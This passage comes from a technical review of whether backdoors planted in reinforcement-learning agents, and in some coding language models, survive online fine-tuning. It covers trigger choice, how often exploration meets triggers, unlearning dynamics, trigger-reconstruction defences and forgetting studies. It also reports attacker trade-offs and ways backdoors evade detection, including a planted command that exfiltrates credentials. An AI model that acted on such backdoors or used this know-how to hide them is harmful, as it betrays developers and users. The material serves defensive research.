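In *BACKDOORL*, the usual trigger is an opponent that stands still, and in three of the four games it does so at the start. An opponent that is trying to win has little reason to stand still, so an agent practicing against strong opponents would seldom see the trigger. An untrained opponent, or one that has fallen over, might stay still quite often. So p depends on the developer's choice of practice opponents as much as on the agent's exploration.

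How often exploration meets the trigger also depends on how long the opponent has to stand still. In a race between four-legged robots, the poisoned agent won 49.9% of games without the trigger. Its win rate fell only to 40.9% when the opponent stood still for 5 steps, but to 31.7% after 10 steps and 5.0% after 100. In the same race between two-legged robots, 5 steps were enough to cut the win rate from 47.1% to 11.2%, so even a brief accidental pause by an ordinary opponent could act as the trigger.

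#### Ordinary objects and events

Ashcraft and Karra's in-distribution triggers are things that belong in the environment. In their LavaWorld task, an agent crosses a grid to reach a green square without stepping in lava. The trigger is a short line of lava squares that forms a cross or a T with the main river of lava. The poisoned agent reached the green square in 97 of 100 test episodes without the cross, and walked into the lava in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

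How often the agent meets the cross during fine-tuning depends on how the simulator places the lava. Suppose fine-tuning lasts a million steps, each episode takes 20 steps, and one in a hundred random layouts contains a cross. The agent would then face about 500 layouts with a cross. If the developer instead used a fixed set of layouts without a cross, the agent would never meet one. The trigger belongs to Ω only in the first case, although the game's rules are the same in both.

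Their other example uses a very common trigger. In the game Pursuit, several agents try to surround a fleeing target, and the poisoned agent's trigger is being one step away from a successful surround. Pursuers normally pass through that position whenever they complete the task, so an agent that practised with the true reward would meet the trigger more often as it improved.

Attackers therefore face a trade-off. Direct experience can't correct the agent's response to a trigger outside Ω, but the attacker usually has to tamper with the agent's observations to show it, and a filter may remove it. Choosing a trigger within Ω makes it easier to stage and harder to spot, but the agent may encounter it during online training. Vyas and colleagues describe a compromise in which the trigger is a set of conditions that are "exceedingly rare" in natural use but that an attacker can arrange. Such a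 trigger's survival depends on whether p is nearer 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁵ per step, and a developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure p.

### Exploration bonuses, action noise and randomised simulators

Developers can make an agent see more of its environment in several ways. Action noise adds small random changes to the agent's choices, so it strays from its usual path. An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely visited. A randomised simulator varies details such as lighting, friction or the placement of objects from one episode to the next.

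Action noise and exploration bonuses change how the agent spends its time within Ω. They make it more likely to meet a trigger mainly when its own actions can produce that trigger. A lander that fires its engines at random will sometimes turn upside down and reach the trigger angle of 3.14. A bonus could then lead it to return to that position, but cannot guide it towards a trigger before it has encountered something similar. Neither method will bring a CartPole cart to the trigger velocity of 100.

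Exploration methods raise the chance of meeting the trigger, p, by less when someone or something other than the agent controls the trigger. In LavaWorld, the simulator places the lava before the agent moves, so exploration affects only whether the agent gets close enough to see a lava cross that is already there. In the version that Vyas and colleagues used, the agent sees seven squares ahead and three to each side. More varied layouts would raise p much more than more random movement would. More varied opponents would have the same effect in a competitive game.

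A randomised simulator can enlarge Ω itself, but only in the ways the developer has chosen. Random weather and road surfaces would give a driving agent many new images, but none with a white square pasted into the corner. The developer could add such squares deliberately. A 4 × 4 patch fits into a 48 × 48 image in 45 × 45 = 2,025 positions. If the simulator pasted one patch into every image, at a random position and in one of eight colours, the white patch in the top left corner would appear on average once every 16,200 steps, or about 62 times in a million. The agent would then see BAFFLE's driving trigger, but only because the developer had guessed that the trigger was a plain patch of about that size. It would still never see a trigger made of an impossible sensor reading.

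## What happens when training does meet the trigger

If the agent meets the trigger during online fine-tuning, how quickly the true rewards remove the backdoor depends on how the agent learns. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value may drop the planted action after a few visits, while one that adjusts its action probabilities directly may need thousands.

### Correcting an inflated value

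Suppose the poisoned data left the planted action in the previous section's lookup table with an estimated value of 10 in a triggered state, although its true value is 0 and the best alternative is worth 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way to 0, so after n visits it is 10 × 0.9ⁿ. The estimate is 5.31 after six visits and 4.78 after seven, when the agent begins to prefer the alternative. The inflated value works against the attacker here because it keeps the agent choosing the planted action, and each choice lowers the estimate.

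The example assumes that the agent observes the action's full true value on every visit. A Bellman target also includes an estimate of the next state's value, which may be inflated too if the trigger is still present there. Suppose the trigger lasts for two steps, and the planted action in the first state gives a reward of −5 and leads to the state described above. Its true value is −5 + 5 = 0, but its first target is −5 + 10 = 5. If the agent passes through both states once per episode, the planted action stops being the highest-valued action after seven episodes in the second state and after nine in the first. If a third triggered state came before these two, the same change would take ten episodes there.

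The correction takes longer when the harm comes late. *PolicyCleanse* reports that, in competitive games, the rewards of backdoored robots can be reliably told apart from those of normal robots only after about 40 steps of failing behaviour. An agent that looks one step ahead must then carry the correction back through its estimates for dozens of states.

A neural network can speed up unlearning because the same white patch in two road images may activate many of the same neurons, so lowering the planted action's value in one image can lower it in the other. But unlearning may be slow if triggered transitions rarely enter the training batches. If a replay buffer holds a million transitions and ten of them are triggered, only about one in 390 random batches of 256 will include a triggered transition.

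The agent may also underestimate the correct action. That action may be missing from BAFFLE's data for triggered states, and CQL lowers the values of missing actions. If the agent estimates the correct action's value at −2, it will keep taking the planted action even after learning that the planted action is worth 0. Forced exploration solves this problem. If the agent chooses randomly between the two actions 10% of the time, it will try the correct action on 5% of its visits and learn that it is worth 5.

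### Why a confident policy changes slowly

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The best known is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. With two actions, a softmax policy turns the difference between their scores, z, into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) of taking the planted action. If the planted action is worth A and the alternative B, the expected return in that state is pA + (1 − p)B, and its gradient with respect to z is:

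p(1 − p)(A − B)

The gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent takes the planted action. This factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the gradient is about 250 times smaller for the same difference in value. At p = 0.999, the agent tries the alternative only about once in 1,000 choices, so it almost never gets evidence that the alternative is better.

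The table uses the values 0 and 5 from the earlier example and a step size of 0.1. It assumes that every visit produces the average update.

| Initial probability of the planted action | p(1 − p) | Visits until it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | about 27 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | about 220 |
| 99.9% | 0.000999 | about 2,000 |

A value-learning agent with the same information needed seven visits. A backdoor in a very confident policy could therefore survive hundreds of encounters with its trigger in unpoisoned training.

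Developers often add an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied, weighted by a coefficient β. With the bonus, the gradient becomes p(1 − p)(A − B − βz), where z is the log-odds of p. When p is close to 1, the factor p(1 − p) is small and shrinks the bonus along with the rest of the gradient. At p = 0.999, z is about 6.9, so a β of 0.01 adds only 0.07 to a value difference of 5. The bonus is more useful before the policy becomes confident. If the poisoned data makes the planted action look 5 points better, training settles at z = 5/β, which gives the planted action a probability of 99.3% with β = 1 and practically 100% with β = 0.01.

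Forced exploration gives the agent more experience of the alternative. But if the algorithm corrects for the forced choices, as an unbiased policy gradient requires, the average gradient still contains p(1 − p). Exploration reduces the noise in the gradient estimate but doesn't make the gradient larger.

Training the policy to imitate the correct action avoids the problem, if the developer knows that action. The gradient is then proportional to p, which is close to 1 when the policy is confidently wrong. With the same step size, about 80 examples would bring the probability of the planted action from 99.9% to 50%.

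### Who controls the trigger and the rewards

All of these corrections depend on true rewards or correct examples. An attacker who controls when the trigger appears can withhold it until training ends. An attacker who also controls the rewards can show the trigger during training and reward the planted action, so that each encounter strengthens the backdoor.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes TrojanentRL, an attack that hides in a component of the training software and survives full retraining of the agent. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, the attack tampers with the buffer that holds the agent's newly collected experience. The agent then learns from altered data, even if the environment itself has not been tampered with.

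Training on a trigger paired with good behaviour may not be enough to remove a backdoor either. Wang and colleagues add camouflage records to a dataset that pair the trigger with good actions, and give them rewards as high as those for the planted actions. These records raise the agent's estimate of the good action's value but never lower its estimate for the planted one. If the estimates were 10.5 for the good action and 10 for the planted one, the agent would behave well, but the planted action's inflated value would remain after the attacker had the camouflage deleted. In some settings, the camouflage didn't fully suppress the backdoor. For one hopping robot, the trigger still cut the return by 26.0% before any deletion.

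### Retraining on a reconstructed trigger

A defender who does not know the trigger can search for one that works and then retrain the agent on it. *PolicyCleanse* does this for games in which the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent. It trains a second agent to play the opponent and rewards it when the suspect agent does badly. In the humanoid robot games, the second agent acts for 10 steps and then stands still for 50, and the defender watches whether the suspect falls. A sequence that makes it fall becomes a substitute trigger, even if it differs from the attacker's sequence. In tests with 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents per game, the search distinguished every backdoored agent from the clean ones.

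The defender then takes recordings of the failures and replaces the agent's actions with better ones, found by trial in the simulator. The agent learns to imitate the corrected recordings, mixed with its own normal play to preserve its skills. The retrained agents won more often against the triggering opponent in all four games. They beat agents fine-tuned with an earlier method on the same number of samples by at least 3% in win rate, though an advantage of 3% is small. The search took about six hours per agent and the retraining about two.

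More triggered examples did not always help. About 1,500 substitute triggers were enough for the best results in the humanoid games, but in a race between four-legged "ant" robots, using more than 1,000 made the results worse.

An attacker can also defeat the search by making the agent fail more slowly. *PolicyCleanse* tested this against its own method, and the altered backdoors escaped detection in all four games. They were at least 19.6% less effective as attacks, but a defender who doesn't find the trigger can't retrain the agent on it.

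Imitation has also worked on robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. In *TMT* (2026), a frozen copy of the backdoored policy chooses actions from a clean view of the scene. A second copy learns to produce the same actions from both the clean view and a matching view with the trigger. The method needs neither rewards nor a separate clean policy, but someone has to supply the triggered views. After this training, the robots completed 92.2% to 95.5% of their original tasks with the trigger present, and success without it changed by at most 2.2%. The policy could already produce the correct actions from clean views, so it only had to learn to produce them when the trigger was present.

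### Exposure with and without knowledge of the trigger

In *SHINE*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a comparison that helps to separate the effect of encountering the trigger from the effect of knowing what it is. They placed backdoored agents in environments where the trigger appeared at random steps and the rewards were true. In the baseline, called direct retraining, the agent continued training there with PPO. It encountered the trigger repeatedly but received no information about which observations contained it.

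SHINE, the method proposed in the paper, first reconstructs the trigger. It examines failed runs to find the steps that contributed most to the failure. At those steps, it looks for the smallest part of the observation that still makes the agent choose the same action, and treats that part as the trigger. It then retrains the agent with PPO in the same environment, but limits how far the policy can change in states that appear trigger-free.

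Each cell below gives the agent's result in the clean environment, then its result where the trigger appears. The first three rows are scores and the others are win rates.

| Task | Before retraining | Direct retraining | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.68 / −0.01 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Breakout | 22.3 / 16.4 | 21.8 / 20.4 | 25.4 / 28.6 |
| Space Invaders | 685 / 108 | 723 / 639 | 835 / 833 |
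| StarCraft team, QMIX algorithm | 99.6% / 19.6% | 99.1% / 82.6% | 99.2% / 99.1% |
| StarCraft team, COMA algorithm | 96.3% / 62.0% | 96.9% / 88.9% | 97.0% / 92.3% |
| You Shall Not Pass (blocking game) | 49.8% / 17.9% | 38.4% / 27.8% | 49.5% / 48.2% |
| Sumo | 29.3% / 10.4% | 23.5% / 23.6% | 33.5% / 32.4% |
| Ant race | 52.0% / 16.2% | 51.0% / 37.6% | 52.9% / 52.4% |

Direct retraining removed more than 60% of the trigger's effect in every task, measured by the absolute drop in score that the trigger caused. In Pong, that drop shrank from 0.69 to 0.25, mostly because the agent became worse at the game in general. Its score without the trigger fell from 0.68 to 0.29, while its score with the trigger rose only from −0.01 to 0.03.

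The Breakout result is weak evidence about backdoors, because clean agents also did worse when the trigger appeared. Their average fell from 27.5 to 19.5, a larger drop than the backdoored agents had. In the other seven tasks, clean agents lost little or nothing.

Exposure alone weakened the backdoors considerably, but in most tasks the trigger still clearly lowered the agent's performance. In the ant race, for example, it lowered performance by 13.4 percentage points. This may be because PPO is a policy-gradient method and a confident policy produces small gradients, or because retraining ended too soon.

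SHINE removed nearly all of the remaining drop. It retrained in the same environment, so more frequent triggers cannot explain its advantage. It also did little harm to normal performance. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents' results fell by at most 0.4 percentage points in the team and competitive games and rose in the three video games. Clean agents given the same treatment changed little, with the largest relative loss in Breakout, from 27.5 to 26.3. Reconstructing the trigger took about 12 hours and retraining about five.

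The SHINE results need some caution because *Plan2Cleanse* reports being unable to reproduce the published performance, despite using the official code for the video games and corresponding with SHINE's first author. The direct-retraining results also come from the SHINE paper, but they depend only on a standard algorithm.

SHINE also can't find the trigger until the attacker has used it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the first attack may already have caused damage by then. In Pong, 20 failed runs were enough to recover the trigger and raise the score to 0.70, but an attacker who waits for one valuable moment would not provide that many.

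### When the reconstruction is poor

Retraining on the wrong trigger can be worse than not retraining at all. Yuan and colleagues scored each reconstructed trigger from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the true one, then retrained the Pong agent with it. The reconstruction from Neural Cleanse, a method designed for image classifiers, scored 0.27. The retrained agent got −0.10 with the trigger and 0.14 without it, compared with −0.01 and 0.68 before retraining.

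A fairly close match was not enough either. FeatureRE, another method for classifiers, produced a reconstruction that scored 0.94, but the retrained agent reached only 0.12 with the trigger and 0.29 without it. SHINE's own reconstruction scored 0.998, and the agent retrained with it reached 0.73 both with and without the trigger.

The way SHINE retrains the policy may explain this. It uses the reconstructed trigger to decide which states are clean, and holds the policy steady in those states. If the reconstruction is wrong, SHINE can treat some triggered states as clean and preserve the planted behaviour it should remove.

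However, the match score alone does not predict the outcome. STRIP, which looks for suspicious inputs by altering them and observing the response, scored only 0.85 in Pong, yet the retrained agent reached 0.62 with the trigger and 0.61 without it.

SHINE also helps less against harder attacks. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SHINE restored all of the lost performance under ordinary attacks, but 72% under an attack that limits how far it falsifies rewards and 87.5% when the trigger was a sequence of images.

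### Planning around the backdoor

*Plan2Cleanse* also searches for triggers, but it does not retrain the agent. It builds a tree of possible opponent moves and explores the branches that hurt the agent most. In a race between humanoid robots, the search found a working trigger from 99.7% of random starting points, compared with 60.9% for *PolicyCleanse* with the same number of practice games. The search is not exhaustive, so it can miss rare triggers.

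During use, the method checks for moves close to the triggers it has found. When it detects one, it simulates several alternative actions and replaces the agent's choice with the best. Each corrected action in the robot races takes about 2,000 simulated steps. Normal performance stays the same because the method intervenes only when it detects a trigger.

In the humanoid race, planning raised the win rate against a triggering opponent from 34.7% to 53.3%, while retraining with *PolicyCleanse* raised it to 39.7%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of planning's gain probably came from better play in general. In the ant race, retraining did better than planning, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%.

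As a baseline in the same experiments, the researchers tested whether an opponent moving at random would set off the backdoor. Within 1,000 games, it did so from 58.6% of starting points in the ant race, but only 3.0% in the humanoid race. They suggest that the ant's limited range of movement makes accidental triggering more likely. Ordinary practice could therefore expose an ant to its trigger far more often than a humanoid.

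Accidental exposure to the trigger may explain a result in *PolicyCleanse*, where the earlier fine-tuning method, which does not search for the trigger, significantly raised the ant's win rate. But the method also worked in You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid game, and neither study counted how often the agents met the trigger during fine-tuning. Learning in ordinary states could also have changed the ant's response to the trigger.

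## Whether behaviour in unvisited states stays the same

If an agent never encounters the trigger during online training, its backdoor is sure to survive only if the agent's behaviour in unvisited states stays the same. That holds for a lookup table, but states share parameters in a neural network, so an update that improves driving on an ordinary road can also change what the agent does when a trigger such as a white square appears.

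### How an update in one state affects another

Let f(s) be one of the network's outputs in state s, such as the score of an action. The gradient ∇f(s) lists how much that output would rise if each parameter rose slightly. Suppose the agent visits s, and training pushes f(s) upwards with strength g and learning rate η. The output in a triggered state s_δ, which the agent has not visited, then changes by approximately:

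η × g × [∇f(s) · ∇f(s_δ)]

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. Raising one output also raises the other if the inner product is positive, and lowers it if the inner product is negative. In a lookup table the two outputs share no parameters, so the inner product is zero and the output in the unvisited state does not change.

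This first-order formula is accurate only for small steps, because the gradients change as the parameters move. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses a similar linear approximation to analyse when further training makes a network forget or keep backdoor features. The sign of the inner product can differ between backdoors, so clean training could weaken one and strengthen another.

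### A backdoor with two weights

Consider a driving policy with a single output:

output = w₁ + w₂ × (1 if the trigger is present, otherwise 0)

The car stays in its lane if the output is positive. If the output is negative, the car leaves the road, which is the planted action. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −3, the output is 1 normally and −2 when the trigger is present.

Clean training never changes w₂, because w₂ has no effect on the output when the trigger is absent. But it changes w₁, which contributes to both outputs. The gradient is (1, 0) in a normal state and (1, 1) in a triggered one. Their inner product is 1, so the triggered output rises by the same amount as the normal one. The last column below treats the output as the log-odds of staying in the lane.

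| Normal output, w₁ | w₂ | Triggered output | Chance of leaving the road when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (before fine-tuning) | −3 | −2 | 88% |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | 73% |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 27% |

If fine-tuning raises the normal output, w₁, to 2, the car still usually leaves the road when the trigger appears. If fine-tuning raises w₁ to 4, the triggered output turns positive and the car usually stays in its lane, although w₂ is still −3. The backdoor is then dormant, but later training that brought w₁ below 3 would reactivate it. Fine-tuning can also strengthen the backdoor. If it made the policy less confident by lowering w₁ to 0.5, the chance of leaving the road when the trigger appears would rise to 92%.

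A real network might keep the backdoor in neurons that normal inputs barely use. But Liu and colleagues erased a face-recognition backdoor by fine-tuning on clean data, which suggests that the backdoor's neurons are not always this separate from the ones normal inputs use.

### Weight decay

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In its plain form, it multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Clean training keeps restoring w₁, because normal driving depends on it, but nothing restores w₂. After n updates:

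w₂ = −3 × (1 − ηλ)ⁿ

If w₁ stays at 1, the triggered output turns positive once w₂ has shrunk from −3 to −1, which takes about 1.1/(ηλ) updates. That is 110,000 updates with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, and 110 million with both at 0.0001.

How the decay is applied can matter more than its strength. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its size. If the software adds the decay to the gradient before this division, w₂ moves by about η per update almost regardless of λ, because w₂ receives no other gradient. With η and λ both at 0.0001, w₂ would reach −1 after about 20,000 updates instead of 110 million.

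Weight decay shrinks weights towards zero unless clean training restores them, so weights that both a backdoor and normal behaviour depend on will stay large.

### How agents forget useful skills

Most of the direct evidence on unvisited states comes from studies of useful skills. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into "close" states, which the agent meets from the start, and "far" states, which it reaches only after learning to get through the close ones. They describe a state coverage gap, in which the agent starts fine-tuning with good skills for the far states but not the close ones. Its skills in the far states deteriorate while it learns to handle the close states. Triggered states resemble far states because the agent learned its behaviour there earlier and does not practise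 it online.

Their smallest example has two states, A and B, and the agent starts in A. Moving to B earns 1, and so does each step spent in B. Returning from B to A costs 1, and staying in A earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy goes to B, stays there and earns 10. One parameter, θ, controls the behaviour in both states:

- The agent leaves A with probability θ.
- It stays in B with probability 2|θ − 0.5|.

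Pretraining in B sets θ to 0, so the agent always stays in B but would never leave A. Fine-tuning from A raises θ, which makes the agent leave A more often but also makes it less likely to stay in B. Training gets stuck at θ = 0.11, where the agent stays in B only 78% of the time and its return is 2.22. The return would be 10 at θ = 1, but it falls before it rises again, so small steps that each increase the return never reach θ = 1.

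In a second toy task, the agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to return home. Its log-odds of moving right are w × o + b, where the observation o is −c on the way out and c on the way back. The agent starts with weights trained on the way back. The gradients for the way out and the way back are (−c, 1) and (c, 1), so their inner product is 1 − c². When c is small, learning to walk right on the way out also makes the agent walk right on the way back, but this effect disappears at c = 1. Consistent with this calculation, the agent forgot more in experiments with smaller values of c. It also forgot more when the apple was farther away, because it reached the way back less often early in training.

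#### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network that had learned to imitate an expert program from 115 billion recorded steps. The network rarely got beyond the first dungeon level, so deeper levels were far states. They fine-tuned it with a version of PPO, either alone or with one of three remedies for forgetting:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most to the old policy.
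- Behavioural cloning penalises departures from the old behaviour in a stored set of states.
- Kickstarting penalises departures from the old policy in the states the agent currently visits.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| PPO from scratch | 776 |
| Fine-tuning with no remedy | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
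| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Fine-tuning with no remedy lowered the agent's score by 88% and left it slightly worse than an agent trained from scratch. The difference between runs with and without remedies may not be due entirely to the remedies, because the researchers also switched off the entropy bonus in the runs that used them.

Kickstarting, the highest-scoring remedy, did poorly at preserving the agent's ability to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon. It uses only states the agent visits, and the agent did not reach Sokoban early in fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning kept training the agent on the puzzle with the expert's recordings.

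#### Montezuma's Revenge

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses a series of rooms full of traps. The researchers pretrained an agent on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then fine-tuned it on the whole game from Room 1. The agent began to enter Room 7 only after about 20 million steps of fine-tuning. By then, its success rate in that room had fallen considerably. The rate improved once the agent was practising there again, but never returned to its original level.

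Behavioural cloning and EWC both kept the success rate in Room 7 close to the original. In tests with three other starting rooms, performance dropped soon after ordinary fine-tuning began. Behavioural cloning prevented most of the drop in two of those rooms, but not in Room 14.

#### A robot arm

The robot experiment shows most clearly that a skill can disappear while it is not being practised. A simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. Its initial policy always succeeded at the last two stages but could not do the first two. The researchers fine-tuned this policy with soft actor-critic, an off-policy method.

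After 100,000 steps, the arm's success rate at the final stage was zero. The network had separate output weights for each stage, and those for the final stage were trained only when the arm reached it. The damage must therefore have come from changes in the shared layers beneath them. As in the two-weight example, behaviour changed although the weights specific to it did not.

The arm relearned the old stages slowly when it reached them again. The researchers scored how much the earlier training helped, where 0 means the arm learned no faster than one trained from scratch and 1 is the maximum. The table gives results for the final stage, with different numbers of unfamiliar stages before the two familiar ones.

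| Unfamiliar stages | Fine-tuning alone | With EWC | With behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

A dormant skill should return quickly with retraining, as the backdoors did when Min and colleagues retrained their image classifiers. Here, with four unfamiliar stages, the old skill gave the arm no measurable head start, so fine-tuning had effectively erased it. But the result depended on the network. In networks with three hidden layers, performance on the familiar stages also fell to zero but recovered fairly quickly. Larger networks did not consistently forget less.

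With behavioural cloning on 10,000 stored examples, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. With only 100 examples it still performed well, although its performance dropped more at the start. Keeping old transitions in the replay buffer also helped, and was more effective than elastic weight consolidation (EWC).

### Would a backdoor be forgotten in the same way?

These experiments show that behaviour in unvisited states can change drastically, but a backdoor may be harder to destroy than a robot's skill. The arm needs a long series of correct movements, so a few errors can make it fail. When its success rate first hit zero, the network still gave high probabilities to some of the correct actions. A backdoor that needs only one wrong turn of the wheel could survive that much damage. But by 500,000 steps, the probabilities had collapsed across all the recorded examples of the skill,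 and damage that severe would probably destroy a backdoor too.

How much an agent forgets also depends on how much it has to learn. Wołczyk and colleagues trained an agent on altered versions of two familiar robot tasks before it reached the originals. The altered versions shifted every sensor reading by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 or more caused total forgetting. The old policy probably still worked after the smallest shift, so the agent had little to learn. In another test, the familiar stages came first, so the agent practised them from the start and forgot nothing. An agent would not practise its backdoor in this way. But if it already performs well after offline training, it may need only small changes online, which would put its backdoor at less risk than the arm's skills.

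Defenders have also used forgetting deliberately. *Selective Amnesia* (2022) trains a backdoored classifier on randomly labelled data until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor, then restores the main task with a small set of clean examples. The defender does not need to know the trigger. But ordinary fine-tuning is meant to improve the agent's normal behaviour, so it may never cause that much forgetting.

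Methods that reduce forgetting could protect a backdoor along with useful skills. In the two-weight example, a penalty that kept the normal output close to 1 would also keep the triggered output close to −2, even if the penalty were computed only on clean states. EWC would also hold w₂ in place if the developer measured the weights' importance on the poisoned dataset, but not if they measured it on clean data alone, where w₂ has no effect. Developers who use replay or tie the new policy to the old one may therefore preserve the backdoor without knowing it.

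### How much reinforcement learning changes large models

Research on language models suggests less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared on-policy reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. With reinforcement learning, the models improved at the new task and kept nearly all their performance on unrelated ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task but damaged old abilities much more.

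The proposed explanation is that on-policy training reinforces successful answers the model already gives fairly often, so it tends to end up close to the original policy. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would rarely have given. Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far the fine-tuned models had moved from the originals on the new task using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models.

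The image experiment also included supervised answers built to solve the task with the smallest possible divergence from the original policy. Training on these answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that staying close to that policy matters more than the type of training.

Later studies disagree about the cause. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, using language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy on other tasks by 27.8 to 38.5 percentage points, depending on the training task. With the reinforcement learning method GRPO, the largest drop was 3.4 points. The paper attributes the difference to training on the model's own answers, but found that KL divergence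 did not always predict forgetting.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested the source of the training text separately from other differences between the methods. They trained small language models to match larger ones, using text written by either the small model or the large one. Which model wrote the text made little difference to forgetting, but the learning rate mattered a lot. Average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The study used distillation rather than reinforcement learning, but it suggests that part of the advantage in other comparisons could come from gentler training settings.

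Harder tests have also shown substantial forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in turn. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the best standard reinforcement learning method averaged 70.1% when tested on each task just after training on it, but 55.9% at the end of the sequence. Supervised fine-tuning forgot more, falling from 62.8% to 40.3%.

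Luo and colleagues argue that a penalty on KL divergence fails to protect old skills reliably because developers measure it on the new task. They prove a limit on the change in performance on an old task:

change in expected reward ≤ B × √(H × D / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer, and D is the average divergence per step on the old task, along answers the old policy would give. To limit the change in a backdoor this way, a developer would have to measure D in triggered states, which requires the trigger. Measuring divergence in clean states isn't enough, because it can be zero even when the backdoor is gone. This happens if weight decay shrinks w₂ to zero while clean training holds w₁ at 1.

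These findings are consistent with the NetHack result. Wołczyk and colleagues trained their NetHack agent with PPO, which learns from the agent's own experience, and it still forgot severely, so this kind of learning does not by itself prevent severe forgetting. Their networks were much smaller than the language models (33 million parameters in NetHack), and their agents had much more to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online off-policy methods, which are common in offline-to-online training, and the robot arm forgot its skills under one such method.

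### Tests with real triggers

None of these studies of forgetting tested a trigger, but newer work on language-model agents has. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models and then trained them on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with GRPO. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the planted action was a command that sends secret credentials to an attacker.

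| Model size | Attack success before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, although the clean data did not contain the trigger. So behaviour in triggered states can change a great deal even if training never visits them. Zhan and colleagues explain this with the inner product of two gradients, one for the clean training loss and one for the loss on the planted behaviour. If the product is negative, a step of clean training should weaken the backdoor. The product was negative in all three models before clean training began. Among variants of the 7-billion-parameter model with similar inner products, stronger backdoors survived better, with attack success after supervised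 fine-tuning ranging from 23% for the weakest to up to 95% for the strongest.

Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, which fits the idea that it alters models less than supervised training does. But the comparison is uneven, because the models had 3,000 supervised updates and only 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also started with whatever had survived supervised training, which may have been the most durable part of the backdoor. The researchers caution that their formula does not predict the effects of reinforcement learning.

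In one case, where the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, attack success for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with only 100 test prompts, that could be chance. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability with a much stronger backdoor, which worked at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7% after GRPO.

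## Poisoned data and old policies kept during fine-tuning

Many offline-to-online algorithms keep the offline dataset and continue to draw training batches from it while the agent practises. The argument that a backdoor survives online fine-tuning assumes that online updates come only from the states the agent visits, which is false for these algorithms. A driving agent that never meets the white square on the road can still train on recordings of it, including the planted action and the false reward.

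In that case online training would renew the backdoor. Poison can also reach the final agent through the network weights left by offline training, or through a copy of the old policy that the algorithm keeps using. The papers that introduced these algorithms describe how each one treats old data but don't include tests with triggers, so the effect on a backdoor is inferred from the algorithms' design.

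### Why developers keep the old dataset

Fine-tuning often fails without the offline data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, removed this data from the online stage of three methods on a simulated kitchen task. With CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), the success rate fell to nearly zero and never recovered. With Cal-QL, a version of CQL that adjusts the scale of its value estimates to prepare for online training, the success rate dropped and then recovered, but improved little, if at all, on its starting level. All three methods worked as intended when they kept the data.

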